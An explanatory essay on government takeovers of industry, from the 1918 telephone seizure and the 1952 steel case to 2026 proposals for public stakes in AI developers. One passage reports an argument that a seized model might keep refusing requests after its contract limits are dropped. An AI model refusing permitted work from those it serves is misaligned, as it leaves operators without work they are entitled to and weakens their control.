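The ranking is approximate, because a small non-voting stake gives the government less control than a priority order does. Permanent government ownership has been rare in the United States. In Britain, the Post Office took over the main private telephone company in 1912, and the telephone system stayed publicly owned until 1984.

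### The telephone takeover of 1918

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the Post Office to own the telephones since before the First World War. His chance came in the summer of 1918, when telegraph workers threatened to strike because Western Union was firing union members. In July Congress let President Woodrow Wilson take over telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems until the end of the war, in return for just compensation. Wilson put Burleson in charge of the telephones and telegraphs on August 1.

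AT&T's managers kept running its network under a contract the company made with Burleson in October. The government promised to cover AT&T's interest and usual dividends and to set money aside for wear and tear. It also continued to pay the fee of 4.5 percent of revenue that AT&T charged its local companies. The contract gave AT&T a guaranteed income in place of an uncertain one at a time of fast inflation.

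Customers and taxpayers paid for the guarantee. Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for connecting a telephone, and in January 1919 he raised long-distance rates. State regulators, who normally controlled rates within their states, objected. The Supreme Court ruled in June that Congress had given the federal government the power to set rates for the duration of the war. Even with the higher rates, the government lost about $13 million on the telephones.

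Burleson was less accommodating to owners who resisted government control. In March 1919 he removed Clarence Mackay, who had fought it, from the management of the Postal Telegraph company. In April, after Burleson's department had put off negotiating for months, about 8,000 telephone operators in New England went on strike for higher pay. They shut down most of the region's telephone service for almost a week and won a raise.

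Burleson had hoped the takeover would become permanent, but Congress returned the networks on July 31, 1919, and let the companies keep the higher rates for up to four more months. Many Americans blamed the government for high prices and poor service, and public ownership of the telephones never came close to happening again. AT&T came out of the takeover stronger. It got its property back with its management intact, and in 1921 Congress made it easier for telephone companies to merge, which helped AT&T absorb competitors.

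### The Navy and RCA

The Navy found a way to influence the radio industry without owning it. It had taken over commercial radio stations when the United States entered the war in 1917, and afterward it asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio, which Congress refused. In the spring of 1919 two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, tried to stop General Electric from selling its best long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company, whose American subsidiary already dominated commercial radio in the United States.

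The officers persuaded General Electric to set up an American company instead. General Electric bought Marconi's American business and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20 percent of the shares, required directors to be American citizens, and allowed a government representative to attend board meetings. Bullard was the first representative. The government bought no shares and had no vote.

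The Navy achieved its main goal, American control of long-distance radio. But RCA soon pooled patents with AT&T, Westinghouse and others, which made it hard for other companies to enter the business, and in 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the arrangement. As with the Bell System, one part of the government had to deal with a monopoly that another part had encouraged.

### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

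In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before their workers were due to strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. Congress had not authorized the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a similar power for labor disputes.

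The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. When Congress has said nothing, Jackson wrote, the president's power depends on the circumstances. The government returned the mills, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

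A law authorized Wilson to take over the telephone companies in 1918, but Truman had no such authority when he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president who seized an AI company without a law authorizing it would probably lose in court too. But the steel companies waited almost two months for the ruling, and they got back the same mills they had lost. Officials who seized an AI company could copy its model weights on the first day. A court could order them to return the company and delete the copies, but it would have trouble verifying that they had deleted them all.

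### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions for using that power on the steel mills, and Congress let it expire in 1953. The remaining powers are useful but narrower. The president can make companies accept defense orders and fill them before other work. He can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and pay companies to expand production. Officials can demand information about an industry, a power Biden used in 2023.

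The Pentagon has used money under the act to buy shares with a company's agreement, as it did in 2025 with the rare-earth producer MP Materials. The act does not let the president take shares from an unwilling company, replace its directors or make its employees stay.

If Hegseth had carried out his threat, Anthropic would have had some good arguments for refusing. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic had always sold Claude with limits on its use, so it could have argued that Claude without them was a different product. The Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering the same model with two clauses removed from the contract. No court has decided the question.

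The blogger jhallard, drawing on technical experience at a frontier AI company, also argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the model may refuse some requests even after the company drops its contract terms. The government would then have to make the company train a new model. Officials could not specify exactly what they wanted, because even the developer does not fully understand how a model's refusals relate to its abilities.

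Officials might have more success by controlling computers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the president might reserve the necessary computing for a government project by using the power to allocate resources. The companies would remain private, but only the government project could train a frontier model. She notes that experts disagree about whether this is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts.

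An older power, still in the military draft law, lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses certain defense orders. Congress wrote it for goods that only the armed forces would use, which does not describe a general-purpose AI model with millions of civilian users.

### Forecasts of a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government project to build AI as capable as people would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies. He also thought officials would not leave a technology of such military importance to a few chief executives, and that an emergency would require a clear chain of command.

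Critics of this forecast thought a full takeover was legally and politically unlikely. AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers, and companies such as Google had built it into the rest of their business. The critics expected "soft nationalization" instead. The government could station inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants, or choose directors, as it did at the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. It would take ownership only if these measures failed.

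The two forecasts are closer than they sound, because Aschenbrenner thought the project might be a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies, with contracts like an aircraft maker's. Events so far fit the gradual forecast better, although the dates he predicted have not yet passed.

The Cairo Review divides the gradual path into three stages. In the first, the government uses tests and reports to learn what companies are doing. In the second, it decides who may use certain models and when developers may release them. In the third, it brings companies into secret work and takes priority in the use of their computers. The United States has not gone through these stages in order. Claude was on classified networks well before the government briefly took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

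Four events could push Washington further, in the Review's account:

- A developer builds a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, especially if it admits that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about an important advance, or can't evaluate it themselves.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access.
- China makes a breakthrough or puts frontier models to threatening military use.

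The first has partly happened with Anthropic's Mythos. The third is less advanced than the Pentagon's heavy use of AI may suggest. The Pentagon had several willing suppliers and planned to replace Claude on its classified networks within months, so it did not depend on any one company enough to need to own it.

### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

On June 5 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, so taxpayers would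 pay nothing.

In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who should profit from AI, writes Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*. At about the same time, the company was waiting for officials to let it release GPT-5.6 widely. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered shares in return for permission, but a government that both owns part of a developer and approves its releases will have trouble convincing competitors that it treats them equally.

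Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that the administration had released no details of its own plan as of July.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to own half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a tax that these companies would have to pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, reducing a 10 percent stake to 5 percent. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could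 put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill would let the government spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, which at $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments. If the fund kept its shares, the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, and developers that spend heavily on computing may not pay any for years.

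If half of the companies' value is $7 trillion, their total value is $14 trillion, so the estimate probably includes chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers. The bill does cover data centers and AI chips. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also predicts that the bill would reach well beyond the leading firms. The companies would probably challenge it in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and they could argue that the bill seizes property and calls it a tax.

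Critics also worry about competition. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that a government with shares in the dominant companies would want to protect them from newcomers. The government owned about 60 percent of General Motors after the company's 2009 bankruptcy, which the paper overlooks when it says the government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. But the paper is right about the conflict of interest. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, yet the commission would still own half of each company and lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers.

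Another bill, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning, which seems right because the phrase does not commit the government to anything.

Adam Thierer rejects all these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people learn which ideas work through competition, and that if the government held a stake, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He would deal with AI's risks and profits through general regulation and broad taxes. His argument is strong against Sanders's bill, because Congress could tax AI profits without choosing directors. It is weaker against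 emergency powers, because a tax would not help officials stop the release of a dangerous model.

### How China steers private companies

China's government can put more pressure on companies than Washington can, but it has not nationalized its leading AI developers. It often invests early instead. In a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71 percent of Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital got the government's money first. These investments often give officials a say in decisions. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

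The Cairo Review argues that Beijing holds back from taking over its best AI developers because they need talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A state-owned laboratory might get plenty of computing power and still fall behind if its researchers left. Beijing would consider harsher measures if an important developer resisted its guidance, if a model caused a political or security disaster, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licenses and direct instructions.

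The Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military industry. American officials have disputed this, and in 2025 one accused the developer DeepSeek of aiding China's military. Either way, China's leaders have been reluctant to take over AI companies, even though no independent court could stop them and they have no objection in principle to state ownership. This suggests that they expect a takeover to damage the company.

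Other governments have bought smaller stakes. In 2026 Britain started a £500 million fund to invest in domestic AI companies, mainly to depend less on foreign ones.

### Whether the staff would stay

The best practical argument against a takeover is that researchers can quit. California law lets them move to a competitor at once, and many are already rich. According to jhallard, much of what they know is unwritten, including which experiments to trust, how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, and which colleagues work well together. Meta hired leading researchers for enormous pay but had not caught up with the best developers when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

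The essay describes a hypothetical case in which coercion goes wrong. The government forces Anthropic to hand over a model, which is out of date within months. It then compels the company to train a more obedient one, which takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave, managers spend their time reorganizing, and investors become nervous. The government has to guarantee the company's debts and demands board seats in return, so it ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

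Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after the Pentagon blacklisted it and Commerce restricted its best models, so government hostility alone did not start a decline. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model or accept new managers. Employees may also have stayed partly because the company was resisting, a reason that would disappear if it lost.

The researchers' other job options also matter. If the government seized one developer, its researchers could join another in San Francisco. If it seized all of them, as it did the telephone companies in 1918, the researchers would have to change fields, leave the country or work for the government. Many might accept government work in a war, as physicists did in the 1940s.

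In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electric utilities. Researchers would earn civil service salaries, and those who objected could leave. In peacetime, pay would probably decide how many stayed.

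That would be disastrous at current pay, but the plan assumes the market has already collapsed, so other companies would be paying less too. Their August essay looks early while Anthropic's sales are still rising, although higher revenue does not guarantee lasting profit.

A laboratory like Sandia would avoid some of the trouble over pay, because its employees would not become civil servants. An AI company could run a government data center for secret work on similar terms and keep its commercial business separate. The company would have to agree to the arrangement, as AT&T did, and the best researchers might still prefer to work on the commercial side.

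The staff's bargaining power may not last. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, and if AI can do more of the research, a developer will need fewer people who are hard to replace. jhallard points out that officials know how to pressure fifteen executives but not two hundred researchers. A government that waits a few years might therefore find a takeover much easier, if automation gets that far.

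### Whether public control would be safer

A government project could protect model weights better than a company can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights. A single project would also have no domestic competitor to race against, so it could stop to fix a problem without losing customers.

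It might still race against China. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the dangers of a US national project with those of lightly regulated private development:

| Danger | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of advanced AI | High | High |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
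| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar harm | High | Medium |

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made these ratings. The institute wants an international halt to frontier AI, so the ratings are not neutral between the options. The pattern is still plausible. Secrecy and central control make it harder for criminals to get a dangerous model, but they also leave fewer people in control of it, and a rival country may treat the project as a weapons program.

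Public control has one clear democratic advantage, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues for seizure mainly for this reason. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but it does not provide for that, and the Constitution would require compensation even if Congress passed a new law. The government compensated the telephone companies when it took them over in 1918, even though the country was at war.

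Elections are also a weak check on secret programs such as SHAMROCK. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, challenge its blacklisting in court and win at least one ruling because it was independent of the government. A state-owned developer would not have that independence. Its employees could object or resign, but the president could replace its managers with people who would do what he wanted.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checks within the project itself. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. Engineers could trigger an emergency pause and report concerns anonymously. Before each new stage, the staff would have to show that it was safe to continue. Congress would have to set up these checks before a crisis, since a president in a hurry would have little reason to accept a board that could overrule him.

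### Wires, people and rented computers

The 1918 takeover worked tolerably well because the value of the telephone business lay mostly in wires, poles and exchanges, which stayed in place. Customers also could not switch to another network, and the equipment was still useful when AT&T got it back a year later. The operators' strike showed that the business depended on its workers even then, but the government could end the strike by raising their pay.

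An AI developer's customers can change suppliers in weeks, and its best model may be out of date within a year. It also rents many of its computers. A government that seized Anthropic would get the model weights and the offices, but it would inherit the company's huge spending commitments, mostly for computing. If the government stopped paying, the cloud companies could stop providing service, unless it seized their data centers too.

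The data centers used to train AI models resemble the telephone network more than AI developers do. They are in fixed places, belong to a few large companies and keep running with ordinary technical staff, and nobody can train a frontier model without them. A government that wanted to repeat the 1918 takeover would do better to seize the data centers and decide which developers could use them. It would need a law from Congress and an enormous sum to compensate the cloud companies.
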